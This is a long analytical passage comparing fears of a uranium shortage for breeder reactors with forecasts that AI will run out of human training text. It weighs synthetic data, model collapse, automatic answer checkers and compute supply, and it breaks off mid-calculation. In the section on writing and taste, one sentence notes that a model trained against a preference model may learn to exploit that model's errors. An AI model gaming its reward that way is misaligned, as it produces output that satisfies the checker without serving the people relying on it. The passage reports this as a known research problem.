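Concern about nuclear weapons changed the politics first. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium it had separated with American help under a civilian programme. Brazil, Pakistan and South Korea had contracted to buy reprocessing plants from France or Germany, and the American government suspected that all three wanted plutonium for weapons. President Ford had praised the breeder in January 1975 as a way to energy independence, but in October 1976 he halted commercial reprocessing. In the spring of 1977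 President Carter deferred reprocessing indefinitely and suspended the licensing of Clinch River. His advisers had told him that the AEC had greatly exaggerated the growth of nuclear power and therefore the threat of a uranium shortage.

Carter stopped the licensing but could not keep Congress from funding the project. After Reagan restarted licensing in 1981, both the White House and Congress supported the project for two years.

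By then Clinch River's rising cost had turned people who cared little about plutonium against it. In a 1982 study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Henry Sokolski cited government-commissioned estimates that uranium would have to cost nearly 18 times its price at the time before the breeder broke even. Many conservative groups opposed Clinch River, and in October 1983 they and the environmentalists persuaded Congress to end its funding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the licensing case that December.

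## Is AI running out of training data?

The best-known forecast of a data shortage comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch published the forecast in 2022 and heavily revised it in 2024. Like the AEC, it compared fast-growing demand with a stock that nobody had measured directly. Enough time has passed to check its estimates of both demand and stock.

### The 2022 forecast

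In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues estimated how much text existed and how fast training sets were growing. One of their five methods for counting text multiplied the world's population by the share of people online and by the 10,000 to 100,000 words that an average user might write in a year, then added up the years. That gave about 2,000 trillion words. A method based on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, gave about 96 trillion. The combined range ran from 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words, though reaching the top would require recording the world's phone calls and private messages. The largest training set at the time had 2 trillion words.

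Much of this text was poor, so they separately estimated the stock of "high-quality" text, meaning text that had passed a filter such as peer review, editing or the approval of many readers. They counted the words in digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code, assumed that these would make up 30 to 50 per cent of a good training set, and scaled up to get 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. Training sets were doubling about every 16 months, while this stock grew by only 4 or 5 per cent a year. They concluded that developers would probably use up the high-quality text around 2024 and almost surely before 2027. The low-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050.

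The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, repeated the early date. The Information found the date there and warned that language models might "soon hit a quality wall", but added that things might not be that bad.

Developers reached the supposed limit roughly when predicted. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. That was more than the central estimate of all the good text in existence. A year later China's Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, about 29 trillion words, which was well above the top of the estimated range. Neither company had run out, because both could use text that the estimate had not counted as good. The forecast was about right on demand but much too low on supply. Villalobos and colleagues had acknowledged that they might be wrong in this way if someone found better methods of extracting good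 text from poor sources.

### The 2024 revision

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the projected date when good text would run out from 2024 to 2028, for two reasons. Penedo and colleagues found in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages could train a better model than hand-picked books and papers. Web pages are far more plentiful, so this multiplied the estimate of good text by five. Muennighoff and colleagues found in the same year that a model could read the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied the usable amount by another two to five. Together, the two changes raise the old estimate of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, to between 110 and 280 trillion tokens. The new central estimate was 300 trillion.

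The calculation starts from the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, and has this form:

effective data stock = text on the indexed web × usable share × gain from repetition

Villalobos and colleagues put the text on the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens. If repetition makes each usable token worth two to five, a stock of 300 trillion implies that between 12 and 29 per cent of the web is good enough to train on. With a gain of three, for example, the usable share has to be about a fifth:

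510 × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion

The 90 per cent range for the stock of usable text was 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. The estimate had grown about tenfold since 2022 because better processing had made low-quality text usable, not because people had written that much more good text. In-situ leaching similarly made low-grade uranium deposits worth mining.

### How the date follows

The revised forecast projected demand from training sets of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, growing 2.4 times a year. This rate is consistent with the growth in training compute, which Epoch AI puts at about five times a year since 2020. Under the scaling rule that the forecast used, the best size for a training set rises with the square root of compute, so fivefold growth in compute implies that training sets grow about 2.2 times a year.

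At 2.4 times a year, training sets reach 400 trillion tokens in 4.2 years:

10 × 2.4^4.2 ≈ 400 trillion

Counted from the start of 2024, that puts full use of the stock in early 2028. Because people keep writing, the stock would by then have grown from 300 trillion tokens to about 400 trillion, at the 7 per cent a year that the 2022 version gave for web text. Allowing for uncertainty, the forecast gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

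The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Years from the start of 2024 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of 400 trillion, growth of 2.4 times a year | 4.2 | Early 2028 |
| Stock half as large | 3.4 | Mid-2027 |
| Stock twice as large | 5.0 | Start of 2029 |
| Growth half as fast (1.55 times a year) | 8.4 | Mid-2032 |
| Growth of 3.7 times a year | 2.8 | Late 2026 |

Doubling the stock delays the shortage by less than ten months, but halving the speed of growth delays it by more than four years. The growth rate is also hard to estimate. The 3.7 in the last row is Epoch AI's own figure for language training sets, from a table that goes back to 2010. Anyone using it in 2024 would have expected the text to run out about now.

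The date also depends on how developers divide their compute. With a fixed amount, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. Under the rule used in the forecast, the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. But small models are cheaper to run, so a company with many users may prefer to "overtrain" a small model by giving it much more text than the rule recommends. Meta trained one version of Llama 3 on ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter.

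With compute held fixed, overtraining by a factor of k multiplies the text needed by √k. Overtraining by a factor of 100 therefore takes ten times as much text, which equals 2.6 years of growth at the forecast rate. So Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the whole stock by 2025 if they overtrained that heavily, and by 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of five.

They did not think a shortage would stop progress. They thought developers could train larger models on the same amount of text, which might be worth as much as another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off. Beyond that, they expected more efficient training, other kinds of data or synthetic data (text that models generate) to fill the gap, because companies would spend much more on these once text was scarce.

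### Where training sets stand in 2026

If training sets had grown as forecast, the largest would now contain about 130 trillion tokens. The table compares the forecast with some of the largest training sets that developers have disclosed, and with those of two more recent models. The totals for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 come from Tramel (2026), which lists such figures with quotations from the developers' reports. The DeepSeek figure comes from the developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

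| Model | Developer | Published | Trillions of tokens | Forecast for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | 32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 30.5 | 60 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | June 2026 | 33 | 85 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | June 2026 | 30 | 85 |
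| K2-Horizon | K2-Horizon project | November 2026 | 22 | 120 |

Training sets were slightly ahead of the forecast until the spring of 2025, but then they stopped growing. From Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, disclosed sets grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and at that rate they would not reach 400 trillion tokens until about 2033. They would have to grow twelvefold by early 2028 to return to the forecast.

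These totals are not strictly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Llama 4 Scout about 40 trillion tokens and its sister model Maverick about 22 trillion, while Epoch AI lists 30 trillion for both. Meta described a mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens that included images and video, so the amount of text was smaller. Developers also split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model that is strong in Korean, counts 12.5 trillion tokens but estimates that other developers' methods would have counted more than 15 trillion. Some totals also include text that people didn't write. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Most of these corrections lower the estimated demand for human text, which puts developers even further below the forecast.

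However, Epoch's table lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, when the forecast was about 41 trillion. The table gives no source for the number. Dividing the table's estimate of the model's training compute by the operations needed per token gives a similar figure, so the number was probably inferred rather than disclosed. If it is right, at least one developer trained on far more tokens than forecast, whether by using new text, repeating old text or generating its own.

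A harder problem with scoring the forecast is that training sets might have stopped growing because developers had no more good text to add. The lack of growth would then be a sign of the shortage.

Microsoft's model is the best evidence on this point, because the company kept synthetic text out of the first and largest stage of training. The model card, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, describes 30 trillion tokens of "publicly available and licensed human-generated data". According to a summary of Microsoft's technical report by Arize, a software company, Microsoft trained the model on less than half of the ordinary web text it had collected, but used the good mathematical text more than five times. This suggests that Microsoft had more ordinary text than it needed and too little good mathematical text. Other developers may have had less text, but at least one large training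 set stayed at 30 trillion tokens for reasons other than a shortage of web text.

### What the compute figures imply

The largest models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are missing from the comparison because these companies do not publish the size of their training sets. Their compute offers an indirect check. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on D tokens has D/20 parameters, so the compute is

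C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

For 400 trillion tokens this gives about 5 × 10^28 operations, which is the level of compute at which the forecast expected a single training run to need the whole stock. It expected developers to get there in 2028. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. That is a hundredth of the compute, and under the rule it calls for a tenth of the text, or about 41 trillion tokens. Anthropic has said that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, for which the rule advises only

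√(10^26 / 0.3) ≈ 18 trillion tokens

By this estimate, the leading developers are using about as much text as the companies that disclose their figures, and the supply of text is far from exhausted.

But the inference is weak, because developers often ignore the rule. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10^25 operations, counting only the active parameters. For that much compute, the rule prescribes fewer than 6 trillion tokens. A company that used 10^26 operations to train a model with the same ratio of tokens to active parameters would need just over 100 trillion tokens. At Grok 4's level of compute, it would need almost 240 trillion, not far short of the whole estimated stock.

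That is an upper guess. The rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so it may not suit designs like DeepSeek's, and developers now spend part of their compute on training that uses little human text. Still, the compute figures are compatible with undisclosed training sets of less than 20 trillion tokens or more than 100 trillion. The forecast's central date is also more than a year away. Its growth rate was too high for the disclosed models after early 2025, but that does not show that its estimate of the stock was wrong, since no developer is known to have tried to use it all.

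### Text that exists but is out of reach

Developers can also lose access to text that still exists. Website owners can tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to collect their pages, and Common Crawl publishes instructions for blocking its own crawler. Publishers can forbid AI training in their terms, sue developers for copying their work, or sell licences. Some developers already buy data. Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* lists commercially acquired data alongside public and crawled data.

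Such restrictions would hardly move the forecast date by themselves. The table above suggests that if the owners of half the usable text withdrew it, developers would reach the limit less than ten months earlier. The damage could be greater, because the text that owners have most reason to protect, such as journalism and books, is probably better than the average web page. But developers can ease this kind of shortage, unlike a physical one, by offering owners more money, and courts or legislatures can loosen or tighten the rules.

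Private text is the largest reserve of this kind. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. They doubted that developers would use much of it, because that would violate users' privacy, the quality is probably low, and rival companies control different parts. They calculated that even if one developer could use all of it, the shortage would come only about a year and a half later.

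Companies that own a platform can train on data that competitors can't easily collect. According to Stanford CRFM, Meta trained Llama 4 partly on public posts from Facebook and Instagram and on people's conversations with its AI assistant. One company may therefore face a shortage while another has more text than it needs.

### Shortages of Chinese and of expert text

Some languages have far less text online than English. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 per cent of web content, while English makes up nearly half. If these shares held for the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, there would be about 250 trillion tokens of English and fewer than 7 trillion of Chinese before filtering.

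Part of the problem is access. Much of the writing in Chinese is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners do not share it with other developers, and Chinese publishers have begun to ban AI training on their work. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training sets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance and farming. Stan reports that Chinese experts think scarce data could hold China back as much as American restrictions on chips.

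Chinese training sets are so large that a general shortage of text is hard to believe. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI have each trained a model on at least four times the estimated number of Chinese tokens on the whole indexed web. They can do this because models also learn from other languages, and Alibaba's training set for Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects. A lack of Chinese text probably limits a model's knowledge of Chinese law, business or medicine more than its general ability, and the government's plan seems to target that specialised knowledge.

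Expert material is scarce in every language. According to Arize, Microsoft's entire collection of good mathematical text came to about 300 billion tokens, equal to 1 per cent of the model's training total. The text was used more than five times in training but still made up only a little over 5 per cent of that total, while computer code made up more than half.

The 2022 paper's count of expert writing is still useful, although the paper's later revision made it less important. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that all scientific papers contain 0.6 to 1 trillion words and all digitised books 0.6 to 1.8 trillion. Together that is at most 3.5 trillion tokens, about a tenth of DeepSeek's training set. They expected such writing to grow only as fast as the world economy, because it requires paid specialists. Better web filtering can find expert text that earlier filters missed, but it cannot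 increase the rate at which experts write. A developer that wants much more expert text has to pay people to write it or get a model to generate it.

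## Can synthetic data replace human text?

Synthetic data, which models generate or rewrite, is AI's nearest equivalent to the breeder reactor, because developers use it to turn abundant material into scarce material. Unlike the breeder, it is already in wide use. K2-Horizon uses it, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens made for pretraining, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text. So far it works best as a supplement to human text, since mixtures of the two have usually beaten synthetic text alone. It can replace the most human text in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

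### Learning more from the same text

The simplest alternative to finding new text is to train on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure how soon this stops helping. They compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than a model of the same size that trained on 178 billion tokens once.

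They fitted a formula to their results. If a developer has U tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass, the training is worth as much as

U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the original text and 16 passes about 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. Even that is too generous, because some models got worse during 44 passes. They were overfitting, which means learning details of the training text that do not help with other text.

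Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found ways to limit overfitting when training small models on only 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. They made weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, up to 30 times stronger than usual, and averaged the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. Extrapolating to many very large models, they estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well, even if it repeated the text. In a test on mathematical text, a group of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat standard training on 73 billion.

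These gains required much more compute. The best single model with 300 million parameters made 16 passes through its 200 million tokens of text. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with that much text would train a model with 10 million parameters for one pass. The larger model used 30 × 16 = 480 times as much compute, and averaging requires several such models. Developers can save text this way only if they have spare compute.

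In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined strong weight decay with a second training exercise, in which the model predicted the next token in passages with some words hidden. They estimated that adding this exercise helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. They also attributed most of the apparent data advantage of diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, to comparisons that used normal rather than strong weight decay. With normal weight decay, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model 3.88 (lower is better). With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42.

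Epoch AI's estimate of the text stock already includes the gain from repeating text. If a further fivefold gain held at full scale, it would delay the shortage by a little under two years at the forecast growth rate of 2.4 times a year, or by almost five years at the rate of 1.4 times a year seen in disclosed training sets since 2024. Nobody has tested these methods near that scale.

### Rewriting web pages

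A developer can also ask a model to rewrite a web page as an encyclopedia article, a set of questions and answers, or a mathematical problem. Most of the facts in the new text come from the page.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Meta on more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text by itself was no better than web text, and textbooks that a model wrote from scratch were notably worse. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the gain may have come from cleaning that a good filter could have done.

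In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic data with filtered text, a harder comparison. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Training on the best ordinary web text gave an average score of 13.77 across 12 tests.

| Pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
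|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

One experiment resembles the conversion of uranium-238 into fuel. Training on good web pages alone gave a score of 11.82, and training on poor ones alone gave 8.83. Replacing half of the good pages with rewritten poor ones raised the score to 12.99. A developer could therefore get useful training data from pages it would otherwise throw away.

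But test scores may overstate the benefit, because many tests consist of questions and answers, like much of the rewritten text. On two tests of common sense, models trained on rewritten text did worse than those trained on ordinary text. Such overstatement may also be why the two studies disagree about the best mixture. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary human text and found that about 30 per cent synthetic data worked best. Niklaus and colleagues measured test scores, which were highest with 60 to 80 per cent synthetic data.

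Rewriting is also cheap. A generator with 1 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 27 billion, and Niklaus and colleagues produced a set of 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of processor time, which would cost about $44,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Variety mattered more than neatness. One generator followed its instructions perfectly but began 7,619 of 10,000 texts the same way. Another finished only 68 per cent of its solutions, but its text was more varied, and models trained on it were better.

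Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much rewriting reduces the need for human text. They again started with 200 million tokens and had a model rewrite each document 32 times. The result was as useful as having 1.48 times as much human text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this to 1.64, and inserting generated explanations between the passages of the original raised it to 1.80.

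The 32 rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens and were as useful as 96 million extra tokens of human text, so it took almost 40 synthetic tokens to replace one human token. The generator was also a much stronger model, from Meta's Llama 3 family, and some of the gain may have come from what it had learned from the trillions of tokens it was trained on. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains all of the gain, because a student model five times larger gained more from the same generator even though it had less to learn from it.

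### Model collapse

If models train on the output of earlier models, their errors can build up. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained a small language model (125 million parameters) on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into short blocks, had the model write a continuation of each one, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for several generations.

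When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, where lower is better) rose from about 20 to 28. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

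Collapse starts with rare material. Suppose a phrase appears in one text in a million, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates a million texts. The chance that the phrase appears in none of them is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37 per cent

If that happens, the next model cannot learn the phrase. Over many generations, common material gradually replaces rare material.

Model collapse happens because each generation's text replaces the last. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it, using language models with up to 125 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. The models got worse each round when new stories replaced the old ones, but not when the researchers kept the original stories and added the new ones. Image models still got worse with added data, but much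 more slowly than with replacement.

They explained the difference with a simple linear model. If new data replace old, each round adds the same amount of error, and the total of 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit. If data accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the total and the error it adds shrinks as 1/n², so the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. Models also got worse when the researchers used equally large sets made entirely of new synthetic text, so the amount of data alone does not explain the difference.

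The web is closer to the second case, since developers can keep old pages. But a shrinking share of new pages is written entirely by people. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show significant signs of AI authorship. Developers can't reliably separate these pages from the rest.

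Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied this situation with a mathematical model that estimates a bell-shaped distribution from a growing pool of data. Each new batch mixes real and generated samples, and the model treats them alike. They proved that the estimate still approaches the truth if every batch contains some fixed share of real data, however small. But progress slows once more than half of each batch is generated. In their model, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data when less than half of each batch is generated, and about 32 times as much when 90 per cent is generated.

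*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, also for a linear model. If even a small fixed share of the training data comes from a poor generator, adding more data eventually stops helping. The two results are compatible because Turgeman and Tirer's generator improves as the estimate improves, while the generator in *Strong Model Collapse* keeps making the same errors. Persistent errors are therefore a greater risk to a developer than machine-written text in general.

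### A breeding ratio for data

Fermi measured reactors by the ratio of plutonium made to plutonium destroyed. A possible counterpart for data is a model's ability after training on its own output divided by its ability before. If this ratio stays above one, each round of training can start from a higher level than the last.

Information theory seems to rule out replacing human text with synthetic data. The data processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information about its source. A model that has learned about the world only from a set of texts therefore cannot write anything that contains more information about the world than those texts do. The ratio of information in its output to information in the texts is at best one, and any errors lower it.

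One way to raise it is to bring in outside information from a search tool, a scientific instrument or a stronger model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Phi-1, a small programming model trained on filtered web code and less than a billion tokens of tutorials and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 matched or beat models three times its size on a standard programming test. Learning from a stronger model helps a developer that is behind, but Phi-1's result can't show that the strongest model would improve, because no stronger one exists to teach it.

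Extra computation can help a model even without new facts. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would already know everything that follows from the data. Real models have limited computing power, so they don't know all of this. The game program AlphaZero started with only the rules and reached superhuman strength by playing millions of games against itself. Those games exposed patterns that it could not have worked out directly from the rules. The rules also determined who had won, which provided a reliable check on each game. More computation could similarly help a model find a proof, but it cannot supply facts that don't follow from what the model already has, such as the date of the sodium leak at Monju.

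A checker adds information by separating good output from bad. Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of problems and makes one attempt at each of 10,000. It gets 2,000 right and 8,000 wrong. Training on all the answers would mostly teach the model to go on being right a fifth of the time. If a program discards every wrong answer, the model can train on 2,000 correct ones. With an imperfect checker that accepts a share a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones, the correct share of what remains is

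0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8b)

| Checker | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Accepts half of all answers, right or wrong | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| Accepts all right answers and a quarter of wrong ones | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Accepts all right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones | 2,000 | 400 | 83% |
| Perfect | 2,000 | 0 | 100% |

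The second checker discards half the data without improving anything. A model that checks its own answers has this problem if it makes the same mistakes when checking as when answering.

Even a perfect checker does not guarantee progress. If the model has a one-in-five chance on every problem, eight attempts at each would give the new training set correct answers to about 83 per cent of them (1 − 0.8^8). If it always solves the same fifth of the problems, more attempts would only add answers to problems it can already solve. Real models fall in between, so developers look for problems that a model solves only sometimes. A correct answer takes five attempts on average at a success rate of 20 per cent, and 1,000 at 0.1 per cent.

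Developers can apply the same idea during training, through reinforcement learning. In the process *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model attempts a problem several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 or 0. Training then makes answers like the successful ones more likely and answers like the failures less likely, and the updated model tries more problems.

Synthetic problems can also be tasks carried out on a computer, rather than questions with written answers. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds such tasks for models that operate computers. Each task has a starting state, an example of the finished state and a program that must return 0 for the first and 1 for the second. A program can pass that test without checking what the instruction asked for, so a second stage looks for faults in the programs and repairs them.

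### Where checking works, and where it does not

The case for synthetic data is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare a result with a known answer, check a formal proof or run a program against tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names both fields as especially suited to automatic rewards, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. According to research reviewed in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), verified synthetic data can be much better than unverified data, and in some settings better than the full set of human-written examples.

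Mathematical text is still limited. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports that the gains from one kind of synthetic mathematical text levelled off near 300 billion tokens. Reliable answers also cost money, and *DE-Venus* (2026) calls the need for them a fundamental data bottleneck. *CPMobius* (2026) describes one workaround, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer is treated as correct. This works if the errors are scattered. But if the model gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the vote will reward the wrong answer.

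Writing, design and other matters of taste have no such test. Developers can pay people to compare answers and train a second model to predict their preferences, but the first model may then learn to exploit the second one's errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that a checker's bias affects whether filtering improves a model or makes it worse. Models that revise their own writing usually stop improving within a few rounds, according to the review *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

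Tacit expertise is also difficult, because experienced doctors and negotiators often can't state the rules behind their good decisions, so nobody can write those rules into a checker. The result of a decision may also take years to appear and may depend on many other factors. Synthetic cases can give a model practice in applying what specialists have written down, but there is much less evidence that they can supply knowledge specialists haven't recorded.

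Physical skills can be checked reliably, for example by whether a robot picks up a cup, but each attempt takes time and equipment. Developers therefore try to make robot data from recordings of people. Lorica describes a system that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of training data by translating human movements into robot movements and inserting robot arms into the picture. Ordinary video shows where a hand moves but not how hard it grips, and the system's developers still combined its output with demonstrations on real robots.

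## Is AI running out of computing power?

Most ways of stretching the supply of human text use extra compute, so a compute shortage would make a data shortage harder to overcome. People who warn of a compute shortage may mean that developers can't train larger models, that companies can't serve all their users, or that suppliers can't provide enough memory, chip packaging and electricity. In 2026 developers had enough compute for larger training runs, but the newest chips were hard to rent and several inputs needed to build more capacity were scarce.

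### Compute for larger models

Analysts count AI chips in H100 equivalents, a unit named after a 2022 Nvidia chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table shows some of the record holders. Those in the last three rows were still planned when Epoch AI published the figures in June 2026.

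| Date | Site | Company | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | xAI | 1,100,000 |
| October 2027 | Goodnight | Google | 2,000,000 |
| January 2028 | Hyperion | Meta | 3,700,000 |

This is faster than before, when *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing power doubled every nine months because the number of chips companies used and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Plans for the period after July 2026 imply a doubling only about every ten months. The slowdown may not be real, because companies can build a site in under two years and may not yet have announced every site that will open by 2028.

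The largest known training run is much smaller than these sites would allow. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If chips average 40 per cent of their top speed, a site the size of Colossus 2 could finish that run in

9.4 × 10^26 / (1.1 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 2.1 million seconds

or about 25 days. GPT-6 Astra came out fourteen months after Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The largest known run therefore less than doubled while the largest site more than tripled. Since 2010 the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year, which would have meant a rise of more than fivefold. Developers seem to have had the chips for bigger runs and used them for other work, although about half of the notable models have no published estimate and some of those runs may have been larger.

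A training run that used all the usable human text would need about 5 × 10^28 operations. Even Hyperion, at its planned size, would take more than a year to complete it. Epoch AI's central forecast is that developers will run out of this text in early 2028. At that point, compute would be a tighter limit than text unless a developer combined several sites or used faster, less precise arithmetic.

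### How much the leading developers use

Leading developers could also take a larger share of the chips that already exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data centre power, which would run about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Anthropic probably had a million or more, judging by reports of its power capacity and its largest known site, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million worldwide. The number running is unknown, so Epoch AI assumed that installation takes three to six months, which leaves 12 to 16 million in operation. Adding the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta brings the laboratories' share to somewhat under half, but the figures for those two are much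 less certain because both companies also use AI chips for advertising, recommendations or cloud customers.

This spare capacity won't last if the leaders keep growing faster than everyone else. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel expected their share to grow faster than this, because the two companies earn more from each chip and can outbid other users. In Epoch AI's example, they would have a little under half of the world's compute at the end of 2028.

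After that, they could grow only as fast as total supply. To keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips. If spending reached $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to pass $8 trillion in 2030, around 7 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Progress would continue even if compute grew more slowly, because companies would still add chips and could reuse them to train new models.

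The total supply of computing power is still rising quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant.

### Compute for serving users

A company needs compute to train a model and again each time someone uses it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce for users and compared that with demand.

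The supply estimate is based on a hypothetical case in which all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, run one large open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. A chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast it can do this. It then generates the answer one token at a time. Memory speed usually limits this stage, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Serving many users together helps because one fetch serves all of them.

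Suppose a rack of 72 GB200 chips serves B users at once, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. The work takes

- 1.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic, and
- 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of moving data.

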